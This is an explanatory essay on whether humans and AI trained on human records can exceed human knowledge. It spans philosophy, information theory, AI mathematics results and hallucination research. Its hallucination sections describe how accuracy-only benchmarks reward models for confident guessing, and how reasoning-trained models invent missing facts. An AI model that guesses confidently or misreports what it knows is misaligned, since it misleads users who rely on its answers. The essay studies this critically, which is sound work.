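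If there are concepts that human minds cannot form, it is puzzling that people never seem to run into facts they cannot represent. Hofweber explains this with a comparison from arithmetic. Adding, subtracting or multiplying whole numbers always gives another whole number, so a being that knew only whole numbers and these operations would never come across ½. It might conclude that there were no other numbers, although infinitely many fractions lie between any two whole numbers. Similarly, people who can describe an event can usually describe its cause, and people who can state a fact can usually state its explanation. Looking for causes and explanations may therefore never lead them to the facts they cannot represent, even if they can represent only a small part of reality.

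This would make no difference to someone who wants to know who ate her apple. It would matter for claims about reality as a whole. The claim that everything is material, for example, might seem obvious to people only because they cannot represent the exceptions. The comparison would fit less well if McGinn were right, because consciousness would then be a familiar fact whose explanation people could not state.

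### What "that" refers to

Halfway through his paper, Hofweber begins to argue against his own conclusion. All four arguments assume that facts exist independently of language, and that a phrase such as "that snow is white" refers to one of them, as "Paris" refers to a city. He thinks this assumption is probably false.

His evidence comes from the way people use words like "something". If Ann needs an assistant, it follows that she needs something, even if there is no particular person she needs. So "something" does not always pick out a thing in the world. Sometimes it only generalises over the ways of completing a sentence. Hofweber argues that "everything" works in the same way when people talk about facts. "People can represent every fact" then amounts to an endless series of claims, one for each sentence *p* of our language:

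if it is a fact that *p*, people can represent that *p*.

Every claim in the series is true, because the sentence that replaces *p* represents the fact. It follows that there are no inconceivable facts. The full version also covers objects without names, such as most real numbers, by assuming that people could refer to any object. Aliens might still have much better spaceships than ours, but they could not represent any facts that we cannot.

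The result is a form of idealism, the view that reality depends in some way on minds. Hofweber thinks the range of things that could be facts depends on us. This also explains why human thought and the facts match so well. He does not think that people decide which of those things are facts, or that they create the world, since electrons existed long before anyone thought about them.

This argument may look like a trick, and Hofweber compares it with a man's claim to own everything, where by "everything" the man means everything he owns. He answers that the man is leaving out things that exist, whereas there is no larger collection of facts for us to leave out. In *Why Our Natural Languages Are Ideal Languages for Metaphysics*, Hofweber (2021) considers a critic who stops asking about facts and asks instead whether people might be missing something else, which she calls "facts*". He replies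 that inquiry aims at the truth and the facts, and that nobody has a good reason to aim at something else instead.

Nagel's nine-year-olds are a problem for this defence. They could use Hofweber's argument in their own language, and "people can represent every fact" would be true as they meant it, even though they could never learn Maxwell's equations. Hofweber could reply that the sentence is true when they say it only because their word "every" covers less than ours does, but an alien could say the same about us. Hofweber admits that people have a strong sense of being limited in this way, but he thinks the reasons to believe otherwise should outweigh it.

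Those reasons rest on a claim about language that linguists and philosophers still dispute. Hofweber considers it a largely empirical question whether people use phrases like "that snow is white" to refer to things. If they do, he accepts that there are probably facts no human could think.

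## Is an AI trained on human records confined to human knowledge?

Language models have proved mathematical statements that nobody had proved before, although they learn mostly from text that people wrote. That training may seem to confine them to human limits, and the computer scientist Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, took a similar view in June 2025, before those proofs. According to NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* (2025), he showed an audience a video of a baby examining its toys and argued that people gain new knowledge from experience in a way that language models still could not.

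There are three separate arguments that an AI trained on human records cannot get beyond human knowledge.

- From data: the records contain only what people recorded, and a machine cannot get more out of them than people put in.
- From imitation: the machine learns to write what people would write, and does not inquire into what is true.
- From concepts: the machine takes its concepts from human language, so it inherits whatever gaps they have.

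An AI could escape one of these limits and still be subject to another. For example, it might discover a great deal that nobody knew but describe all of it in human terms.

### What processing cannot add

The argument from data has a mathematical core, the data-processing inequality. Let W be some feature of the world, X a record of it, and Y anything that a person or machine produces from the record alone. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) gives the inequality as

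I(Y; W) ≤ I(X; W).

The mutual information between X and W, written I(X; W), is the average number of bits by which reading X reduces uncertainty about W. Suppose a witness watches a fair coin toss and writes down the result, but gets it wrong one time in ten. A reader who knows nothing about the toss lacks one bit, and the witness's note supplies about 0.53 of it. If a copyist then miscopies one note in ten, her copies are right 82% of the time and supply only 0.32 bits. A perfect copyist would preserve all 0.53 bits but could not add to them, however clever she was, because she never saw the coin.

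The proof counts the information that X and Y together supply about W, first starting with X and then starting with Y:

I(X; W) + I(Y; W | X) = I(Y; W) + I(X; W | Y).

The second term on the left is what Y adds for someone who already has X, which is zero because Y came from X alone. The last term on the right cannot be negative, so I(Y; W) cannot be larger than I(X; W).

If every trace of Caesar's last breakfast has disappeared from the record, no analysis of the record will reveal what he ate. *Destruction is a General Strategy to Learn Generation* (2026) sums this up as "you cannot know what has been forgotten before you heard about it". A model also cannot learn more about the world by writing new text and training on it. *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (2026) points out that random choices don't help either, unless they are connected to what the model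 is supposed to learn about.

But the inequality limits a reader to the information in the *whole* record, which may contain more than any one contributor knew. If three independent witnesses each report the coin correctly nine times in ten, the majority report will be right 97.2% of the time. A machine that has read one note about Ann's coin and another about Ben's key can also combine them into a fact that neither Ann nor Ben knew.

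Something similar has happened in medicine. In 1986 the American information scientist Don Swanson noticed that some articles reported that fish oil makes blood less thick, while others reported that people with Raynaud's syndrome, whose fingers go cold and numb, have unusually thick blood. The two groups of researchers rarely cited each other. Without making any new observations, Swanson suggested treating the syndrome with fish oil, and a small trial later found that it helped some patients.

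### What the inequality leaves open

Few people can tell at a glance that 8,051 is 83 × 97, so someone who works it out has learned something. Shannon's measure doesn't count this as new information, because the number already determines its factors. *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (2026) explains that the classical measures of information assume an observer with unlimited computing power and memory, who would never need to calculate anything.

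The inequality therefore places no limit on proving theorems. The axioms of arithmetic already imply every theorem that anyone will prove from them, but people don't know most of those theorems. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* instead proposes measuring information for observers with limited time, and shows that a calculation can greatly increase information measured this way. Even *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026), which gives reasons to doubt that language models will soon improve themselves, accepts that more computation can reveal consequences implicit in fixed data.

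Records can also contain patterns that nobody has noticed. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) mentions work from 2019 by Vahe Tshitoyan and colleagues, who trained a very simple model on about three million materials science abstracts. It learned only which words tend to appear near each other. When they trained it only on abstracts from before a certain year, the materials it placed closest to "thermoelectric" (able to turn heat into electricity) were much more likely than others to be studied for that property in the following years. The model may partly have been predicting what researchers would find interesting, which is easier than predicting how materials behave.

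Finally, the inequality applies only if Y depends on the world through X alone. *An Information-Theoretic Criterion* calls such a process "information-closed". A model that reads a thermometer, runs an experiment or receives a correction from a user is not in a closed process, because it gets information from outside its training data. The argument from data is sound for a model that has only its training data, but even that model could prove new theorems.

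### How imitators can beat their teachers

*Imitation versus Innovation* (Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik, 2023) compares large models with other means of passing on culture. It argues that imitation lets people benefit from discoveries without repeating them, but someone must first make those discoveries by exploring the world to find out what is true. In one of the paper's tests, people and models had to choose an object for drawing a circle without a compass. A ruler is more closely associated with drawing, but a round-based teapot would work. Young children usually chose the teapot, and most of the models tested did worse. Those models are now several generations old, and the paper's subtitle says only that models cannot do these things "yet".

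An imitator may also become better than the people it imitates. For example, a model that learns chess from the games of three players, each with a different weakness, might play better than any of them.

| Player | Openings | Middle game | Endings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Good move | Good move | Blunder |
| Ben | Good move | Blunder | Good move |
| Cara | Blunder | Good move | Good move |

Each player finds the good move in two thirds of these positions. A model that imitated the mixture perfectly would do no better, since it would play the good move with probability 2/3 in every position. But developers can make a model favour its more likely options by lowering a setting called the temperature, *T*. The setting raises each probability to the power 1/*T*, then rescales them to add up to 1.

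| Temperature | Good move | Blunder |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 33% |
| ½ | 80% | 20% |
| ¼ | 94% | 6% |

At a low enough temperature, the model almost always plays the good move and beats all three of its teachers, although it has learned only how they play.

*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a model can play chess better than the people whose games it learned from. The researchers trained models on records of online games, each time leaving out players above a certain rating. At very low temperatures, where a model almost always picks the move it rates most probable, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at about 1500. A third model, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not surpass those players. The researchers suggested that those players' moves were not varied enough.

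Lowering the temperature corrects only mistakes that most of the teachers don't share. If Ann and Ben both blundered in endings, the model would blunder there nearly every time. The method also cannot produce a good move that nobody in the records would have played. A rating of 1500 is far below a master's, and to surpass the best human players, a model needs some other way to tell good moves from bad ones.

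### Searching and trying things out

One way is to generate many attempts and check them. If a model has a chance *p* of solving a problem on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

If each independent attempt has a one in a thousand chance of being right, the chance that at least one is right is about 63% after 1,000 attempts and more than 99% after 5,000. Without a way to check the answers, there would be no way to tell which of the thousands was right. But in many subjects, checking an answer is far easier than finding it, as with the factors of 8,051. If the chance is zero because the model can never produce the idea it needs, more attempts won't help.

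In May 2025 Google DeepMind presented AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models suggest changes to a computer program, an automatic test scores each new version, and the best versions become the starting point for further changes. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices, which are tables of numbers, using 48 separate multiplications. The method taught in schools takes 64, and one that Volker Strassen discovered in 1969 takes 49. AlphaEvolve's method uses complex numbers, but within weeks mathematicians had found a version that doesn't need them. Google DeepMind also tried the system on more than 50 open mathematical problems, and said that it matched the best known answer in about three quarters of them and improved on it in about a fifth. It could work only on problems where a program can score the answers.

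Reinforcement learning goes further by changing the model itself, so that whatever led to a high score becomes more likely next time. AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned chess this way without seeing a single human game. It had the rules and a neural network that suggested moves and estimated who would win. During training it played itself:

1. Before each move, it used the network's suggestions to look ahead at possible continuations.
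2. This usually revealed a better move than the network's first choice.
3. After the game, training adjusted the network towards the moves that looking ahead had favoured, and towards the actual result.
4. The improved network then made the next search better.

After about 44 million games against itself, AlphaZero played 1,000 games against Stockfish, then one of the strongest chess programs. It won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest. The rules of chess already determine which moves are good, so AlphaZero's success is consistent with the data-processing inequality. But its knowledge of chess did not start as human knowledge, and some of it was new enough for researchers to teach to grandmasters.

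In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton argue that AI systems should learn mainly from their own experience. They think human data has brought language models a long way, but that it is running out in mathematics, programming and science and cannot contain discoveries people have not made. They expect the next systems to learn by acting in the world over long periods and to be scored on results, such as health measurements or exam marks, rather than on a person's opinion of what they plan to do.

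Chess is an unusually favourable case, though, because its rules are complete and a machine can play a game in almost no time. A drug trial can take years, and nobody knows the rules of biology well enough for a machine to learn from simulated trials instead.

Researchers also disagree about how much reinforcement learning adds to a language model. In 2025 Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University compared models before and after such training. The trained models did better when they had only one attempt at each problem. But with hundreds of attempts, the original models solved more problems, which suggests that training had mostly made the models more reliable at what they could already do. Later that year a team at Nvidia trained a model for longer and reported that it could solve some problems that the original failed on every attempt. Both groups used small models by the standards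 of 2026, so neither result shows what reinforcement learning does for the strongest systems.

### Erdős's open problems

Open problems in mathematics are a good test of whether models can get beyond human knowledge, because their training data should not contain the answers. But it can be hard to know whether a problem is open. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager, Kevin Weil, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved problems of the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that GPT-5 had only found solutions already in the literature. Thomas Bloom, who maintains a catalogue of Erdős's problems, said he lists a problem as "open" when he doesn't personally know of a solution.

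The evidence became much stronger in 2026. In May, OpenAI announced that a model had disproved an Erdős conjecture about how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. According to Quanta Magazine, the proof used a branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to the problem, and related techniques led to solutions to other important problems within days. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented solutions to, or substantial progress on, ten more long-standing problems. People helped prepare the manuscripts, and the model translated the proofs into Lean so that a computer could check them. SiliconANGLE (2026) points out that a mathematician must still confirm that each Lean statement matches the original problem.

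Companies choose which successes to announce, so their announcements don't show how often their models fail. The research institute Epoch AI therefore built a test from 68 open problems that Bloom considered especially difficult and interesting. Its *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes the first results. Five models each had one attempt at every problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. They had no internet access but could consult an offline library of mathematics papers, and a solution counted only if it passed a Lean checker.

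OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, and the other four models solved none. Astra solved three more in further attempts with larger budgets. Each of its solutions cost between $47 and $1,384, but all the attempts together cost more than $220,000. Astra found one of the counterexamples in all six attempts, but it produced two of the proofs in only one of three attempts each. Epoch AI concluded that mathematical breakthroughs by AI are "real but still fairly uncommon".

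Having to write every proof in Lean makes the test harder, because a proof may depend on results that nobody has yet translated into Lean. Experts have needed 1.2 million lines of Lean for the 18-page proof about unit distances. The figure could still be too high, because Bloom could again have missed an existing solution. This is less likely for problems that he chose for their importance, and it would hardly explain all five.

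Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October. Many of these solutions were in a much larger collection that OpenAI had released earlier that month.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with claimed solutions to, or progress on, 372 groups of math problems. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that the company gave the model about 4,000 problems, and that the average result took as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's most expensive public service. OpenAI said nearly every result came from one AI agent answering a single prompt.

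Dividing 372 by 4,000 gives about 9%, which is not a success rate because OpenAI published only the results it considered significant, and some of them are partial. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has asked the company to list the problems its model failed to solve. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, he also advises treating the claim about single prompts as unverified until other people can use the model.

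Checking has confirmed some of the work and exposed mistakes in other parts. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of release because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction on which the other two relied, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The company revised another 14, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had proofs in Lean by late November. Sutherland expects most of the remainder to be right or repairable, but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones.

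Even a Lean proof can be misleading about what a paper has established. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to a famous problem about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) describes a study in which Anders Hansen and his team at Cambridge found that the Lean proof did not match the paper's argument. Hansen thinks the Lean proof probably solves the problem, but with a different argument.

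On 26 October, OpenAI made further claims, including a disproof of the exponential time hypothesis and a proof by its model that Yang-Mills theory, which physicists use to describe the forces inside atomic nuclei, has a sound mathematical basis. A committee of physicists kept the 1,147-page claimed proof private for about a month while they examined it. After its release, the mathematical physicist Peter Woit called the company's claims misleading in *The Shepherds Release the Flock*. He denied that the material solves half of the prize problem about the theory, and found few of the new ideas he thinks a solution will need. His reading was quick and hostile, but no independent experts have yet confirmed the larger claims.

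Despite these doubts, some of the results are almost certainly correct and new. If so, the training data did not confine the model to what people had already proved. A weaker form of the argument from imitation still holds, since people set most of the problems. Several mathematicians suspect that the model generated some of the problems itself, because they are so specialised or contradict what experts believed. OpenAI did not answer when *Scientific American* asked about this.

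### Who found the enzyme?

Biology is a better test of the argument from data, since nobody can deduce what an enzyme does from axioms. Anthropic announced in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) that its model Claude had discovered an unknown group of enzymes with little human direction. Biologists first noticed CRISPR, a bacterial defence system, as an odd pattern of repeats in bacterial DNA, and later turned it into a tool for editing genes.

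Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues explain in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* why such patterns are easy to miss. Genetic databases hold billions of sequences, and biologists normally search them with programs that look for features chosen in advance. A person might spot something unexpected, but nobody can read that many sequences.

Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* reports that Anthropic's biologists asked Claude for "interesting new examples" of reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. About 950 copies of Claude searched for 21 hours, picked out about 3,500 candidates and narrowed them to 20. One copy found that, in viruses that infect bacteria, the gene for one of these enzymes sits beside a series of repeats, each about 200 DNA letters long.

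Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus* (2026) reports that Anthropic's team followed up by first checking RNA data from infected bacteria, collected in a 2022 experiment that did not study these repeats. The data showed that the repeats produce many small RNA molecules. The team then put the repeats into other bacteria and found small RNA molecules again. Nobody has shown what the system does, or even that the supposed enzyme copies RNA into DNA.

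A few days after the announcement, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who had recently completed a doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, said that his unpublished research described essentially the same thing. He had used Claude extensively in that research and, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), said that his team had been sharing its work with the model. Anthropic disputes his account. Two mathematicians had similarly alleged that OpenAI used their data and ideas for the Navier-Stokes solution, which OpenAI denied.

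If Claude did learn of the repeats from Mestre, it passed on a human discovery, much as Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik would expect. Yoon and colleagues say their transcripts show that Claude recognised the repeats by examining the DNA. The transcripts are good evidence of how the search went, but they cannot rule out that earlier training made Claude more likely to look in the right place. Mestre could also be right that he found the repeats first, even if Claude learned nothing from him. In that case, Claude found something that was missing from the published record but that a person already knew.

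### New results and new concepts

All these discoveries are about things people can already describe. Repeating DNA next to a gene is an ordinary idea in biology, even if nobody had noticed that particular repeat. Epoch AI's test could hardly have produced any other kind of discovery, because people had written all 68 problems in terms mathematicians already use.

New concepts are harder to identify in mathematics, because mathematicians define them using old ones. Around 1830 the French mathematician Évariste Galois used what we now call groups to explain which equations can be solved by a formula like the quadratic formula. A group is roughly a collection of operations, such as the rotations of a square, in which doing one after another gives an operation in the collection and each can be undone. A mathematician in 1730 could have understood this definition. The concept was new because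 it picked out something nobody had thought to study, and it explained a great deal besides equations.

By this standard, an AI has formed an important new concept if people or other AI systems adopt it and find that it explains things it was not designed for. The proof about unit distances comes closest, because mathematicians soon used related techniques elsewhere. But its main novelty was connecting an old problem with a branch of mathematics that people had developed for other purposes. The 722 manuscripts also build heavily on human work. Thirty-seven of them cite one Japanese mathematician, Osamu Fujino, a total of 120 times, according to an analysis described in Toyo Keizai's *研究活動はAIに奪われるのか､それとも加速するのか*.

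The evidence so far shows new results and new connections between human concepts, but no clear case of a new concept. The manuscripts may already contain one. Mathematicians have had them for less than two months, and some are so badly written that experts could not follow them.

*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* raises the question of whether models can build on their own innovations, as each human generation builds on the last. A model's weights normally stay fixed after training, so it doesn't remember a proof it found yesterday. But once somebody publishes the proof, later models can learn from it. Epoch AI treats this as a nuisance because it will have to exclude solved problems when it tests those models. Publishing such proofs could also let AI systems accumulate knowledge that did not come from people.

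The argument from concepts doesn't show that an AI could never form a new concept, even if none has yet. Children also take their first concepts from other people's language, and some grow up to invent new ones. Silver and Sutton imagine a machine trained to reason like the people of 5,000 years ago, which might have explained physical events by spirits. A machine trained on the thought of 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. They think a machine can get past the assumptions it learned from people only by making predictions, acting on them and seeing what happens, which is also how people replaced those ideas.

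In a stronger version of the argument, the machine inherits a form of thought instead of particular concepts. Wolpert worries that finite strings of symbols may be unable to express some of reality. A language model would have this problem at least as badly as people do, because everything it reads and writes is a finite string. Reinforcement learning would not obviously help, since the model's attempts and their scores are also finite strings. But this is a limit only if Wolpert is right about strings in general.

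Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has suggested testing whether a machine can form a new concept by training a model only on what people had written by 1911 and seeing whether it could arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. The data-processing inequality doesn't rule out success, because the records of 1911 already included the unexplained turning of Mercury's orbit and the mathematics of curved spaces.

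## Can an AI system tell what it does not know?

An AI system that proves new theorems still has unknown unknowns, as people do. Eric Holloway, who has a doctorate in electrical and computer engineering, argues in Mind Matters' *What Computers Can't Know* that the only way to prepare for an unknown unknown is to expect the unexpected, and that people can do this but no AI ever will.

### Expecting the unexpected

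Holloway's argument uses the same measure of complexity as Legg's, the length of the shortest program that produces something.

1. Whatever is unexpected is unpredictable, so no short program produces it and its complexity is high.
2. If a program could measure complexity, a short program could search for an object more complex than itself and print it. But then a short program would produce that object, so its complexity would be low after all.
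3. So no program can measure complexity, and no computer can tell whether something is unexpected.
4. People can tell.

The second step is a well-known theorem, but Holloway gives no argument for the fourth. A person who could measure complexity would be doing something no computer can do, and Lucas and Penrose tried and failed to show that people have abilities of that kind. Ordinary experience suggests that people can't measure complexity either. Few people who saw the digits of π from the thousandth place onwards would realise that a short program produces them.

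The first step is also doubtful. A million tosses of a fair coin almost certainly have no short description, yet they surprise nobody, while a million heads in a row would astonish anyone despite having a very short description. Whether something is unexpected depends on what was expected, and a program can have expectations in the relevant sense. A bank's computer that blocks a card payment from a country the customer has never visited is reacting to something unexpected without measuring its complexity.

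Holloway adds that computers cannot be truly creative, because they cannot knowingly increase complexity. But a computer with a source of random digits can print a million of them and report that the result is almost certainly highly complex, since nearly all long strings are. It can't prove that this particular string is complex, and few people would call the string creative.

The argument from complexity therefore doesn't separate machines from people. Experiments are needed to find out whether existing AI systems handle their own ignorance worse than people do, and they should test at least three abilities that a weather forecaster also needs. The first is calibration, which means that it rains on about 30% of the days for which she gives a 30% chance of rain, and similarly for other percentages. The second is declining to answer when she can't know, for example when asked whether it will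 rain on a particular afternoon ten years from now. The third is noticing when her records may no longer be a good guide, for example after a volcano fills the sky with ash.

A forecaster could have one of these abilities without the others. If she gives the yearly average chance of rain every day, she is calibrated, but her forecasts are useless and she would never notice the volcano.

### Why good predictors invent facts

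Researchers call a language model's plausible but false statements "hallucinations". Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, prove that a model will produce them at a certain rate even if all its training data is true. Their theorem concerns facts that no rule determines, such as what somebody had for lunch.

One definition of calibration for a model that writes text is, roughly, that the pieces of information it produces with a given probability should on average be equally common in ordinary text. Pre-training pushes models towards this because it rewards them for matching the text they learn from.

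Suppose the training data contain 100 million statements of people's birthdays, and 20 million of them are about people whose birthdays are stated only once. By the Good-Turing estimate, about 20% of further birthday statements would be about people who are not in the data. A model that imitates the text will also state birthdays for such people, in the same confident tone. But it can only guess the date, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so about a fifth of its statements about birthdays will be false.

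Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extend the result to models that answer questions and may say "I don't know". They show that, with a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ *s* − 2/*w* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ.

Here *N* is the number of training statements, *s* is the share of them about people who appear only once, *w* is the number of wrong answers to each question, and δ measures how far the model is from being calibrated. With *s* = 0.20, *w* = 364, *N* = 100 million and δ = 0, the error rate is at least

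0.20 − 0.005 − 0.015 = 0.18.

The paper also describes a calibrated method whose error rate in this example would be at most about 20.1%, so the bound is close to the best possible. However, the bound is useless for small amounts of data. With 1,000 statements, for example, the square-root term is greater than 1 and the bound falls below zero. *Innovation* (2026) points out that, without a further assumption, the original theorem's bound becomes uninformative if the training data are too large compared with the number of statements they leave out.

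The theorem explains only some false answers. In Kalai and Vempala's example, if half of all posts about people's lunches described something no other post mentions, about half of a calibrated model's statements about lunches would be false. But most published articles appear in many lists of references, so the theorem doesn't explain why models have often invented articles. It also doesn't apply to facts that follow from a rule, such as 572 being less than 120,523.

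A model can avoid inventing birthdays by saying "I don't know" whenever it has no information about a person. It would then no longer be calibrated in Kalai and Vempala's sense, because that answer seldom appears in ordinary text about birthdays. But it could still be calibrated in the forecaster's sense, since it could correctly give each date a 1 in 365 chance. The false statements arise when the model states one of those dates as fact. A person required to supply plausible birthdays for strangers would make the same mistakes.

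Kalai and colleagues say that false answers are inevitable only for "base" models, which have been pre-trained but not post-trained. A program that looked up answers to a fixed list of questions, used a calculator for sums and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never give a false answer. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* adds that no model's accuracy will reach 100%, because some questions have no answer that anyone could find.

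### How tests reward guessing

Post-training could teach models to admit ignorance, but it often fails. Adam Kalai's paper describes asking the model DeepSeek-V3 for his birthday and telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers test their models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right scores better on average than admitting ignorance. Nine of the ten popular tests that the paper examines give no credit for "I don't know".

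The paper proposes telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold *t*, and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, its average score for answering is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*),

which is positive only if *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer costs nine points.

| Chance of being right | Average score with no penalty | Average score with a nine-point penalty | Score for "I don't know" |
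|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.40 | −5.00 | 0 |
| 80% | 0.80 | −1.00 | 0 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0 |

This gives developers a reason to train models to guess, but they don't have to, because a company chooses its own rewards in post-training, whatever the public tests measure. Still, some evidence points to post-training as a cause. When OpenAI gave GPT-4 multiple-choice questions in 2023, the probabilities the model assigned to its answers matched its accuracy closely before reinforcement learning and much less closely afterwards.

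*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a peer-reviewed version of the paper, keeps the same two-part explanation. Researchers have also begun to build the idea into training. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) describes a model that earns a reward for saying "I don't know", and each question includes a sentence that indicates how large the reward is.

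### Inevitable but possibly rare

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, argue that a language model will make some mistakes however many examples it is trained on, whether or not the facts are rare. They treat the model as a program that answers every possible question, and the truth as a function that assigns each question its one right answer. In a diagonal proof, they list every version of the model, after no training examples, one example, two examples and so on, and define the right answer to the *n*th question as something other than the *n*th version's answer. Every version therefore gets at least one question wrong, and a small change to the definition makes each version wrong about infinitely many.

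The weakness of this argument is that it defines the correct answers so that they contradict the model's. A teacher could prove in the same way that every student must make mistakes, by writing the answer key after collecting the exam papers. The proof shows that no program can learn *every* possible function from examples, but it doesn't identify a real-world question that models must get wrong.

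Xu and colleagues do give more natural examples, such as Presburger arithmetic. Any procedure that can decide every statement in it is extremely slow on some long statements, so a model that has to answer within a reasonable time must get some of them wrong.

A model can only partly avoid error by declining to answer. Xu and colleagues allow a model to say "I don't know" any number of times, and one that never answers is never wrong. But if it answers a question that was not in its training data, they can define a truth that makes the answer false. This is much weaker than showing that the answer *is* false. The theorem also doesn't cover models that get information from other sources, such as a search engine or a calculator.

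Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) reply in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*. They accept the theorem and strengthen it by proving that a single assignment of right answers can make every possible program wrong infinitely many times. But infinitely many mistakes can still be very rare. Suppose a model receives question 1 half of the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth of the time, and so on. If it is right about the first 20 questions and wrong about all the rest, it is wrong about infinitely many questions, but the chance of receiving one of them is less than one in a million.

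Suzuki and colleagues prove that enough correct training data can make the probability of a false answer as small as anyone likes. Their method memorises the answers to all questions up to a certain length, which takes an enormous amount of data, as they acknowledge. With 26 letters and a space, there are about 200 trillion possible strings of ten characters. Their proof also assumes that later questions come from the same source as the training questions, with the same frequencies, so its guarantee does not cover new kinds of situations.

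### Measuring when models decline

In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models on 20 collections of questions, some of which had no definite answer. One example is how much of a drug to give a dog when the dose depends on its weight and the weight isn't given. Others rest on a false assumption or concern events after the model's training.

The models did well on questions whose answers nobody knows, but poorly on the other kinds. Larger models were hardly better than smaller ones. Training for step-by-step reasoning reduced the rate at which models correctly declined to answer by an average of 24% in the two cases the researchers compared directly. Models trained this way often invented the missing information. Sometimes their intermediate steps included doubts, but they still gave a definite final answer.

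The models in this study included GPT-4o and o1, which are now old. Another model judged whether each response counted as declining to answer, and its judgments matched people's about 88% of the time. The broad pattern is probably reliable, but it doesn't show how the models of late 2026 would do.

*Beyond "I Don't Know"* (2026) tests whether a model can tell a flaw in the question from a gap in its own knowledge. A question about Kalai's birthday, for example, has no flaw, even if a particular model can't answer it. *Abstain-R1* (2026) uses an older collection that includes 1,032 questions three people all considered unanswerable. It reports only how often models decline these questions, so a model that declined every question would get a perfect score.

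The company Artificial Analysis tests AI models' knowledge and caution with difficult questions about subjects such as law, health and software. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model doesn't answer correctly. The table shows the company's published figures converted into shares of all questions. The 2025 figures come from *AA-Omniscience* (2025), and the 2026 figures come from *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a revised test with harder questions.

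| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly answered | Right, as a share of right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (2025) | 39% | 49% | 12% | 44% |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 39% | 39% | 22% | 50% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku (2025) | 16% | 22% | 62% | 42% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (2026) | 68% | 22% | 10% | 76% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (2026) | 59% | 5% | 37% | 93% |

The figures for 2026 are approximate because they are based on the assumption that the company's net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Claude Fable 5.1 gave more right answers than Gemini 4 Carbon, but also about four times as many wrong ones. A model that declines many questions can still be unreliable when it answers. Claude 4.5 Haiku declined most questions, and fewer than half of the answers it gave were right.

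The best models have improved quickly. According to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, only four of the first 40 models had a positive net score, and the highest was 13. Gemini 4 Carbon scores 54 on the harder version of the benchmark.

Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, had the lowest hallucination rate on that version, at 4%. But its net score was not among the top three, so it probably answered no more than about half of the questions correctly. In an earlier ranking, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, the lowest rate was 1%, achieved by MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model that presumably declined to answer almost all the questions.

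### Noticing that something is new

Most of these tests use familiar kinds of question, so they provide little evidence of whether a model can recognise an unfamiliar situation. *PhantomBench* (2026) comes closer by asking models about concepts that don't exist, and reports that their behaviour on these questions is a good guide to how they handle rare real concepts. Still, an ordinary question about an invented concept is much less unfamiliar than a volcano that makes all the forecaster's records unreliable.

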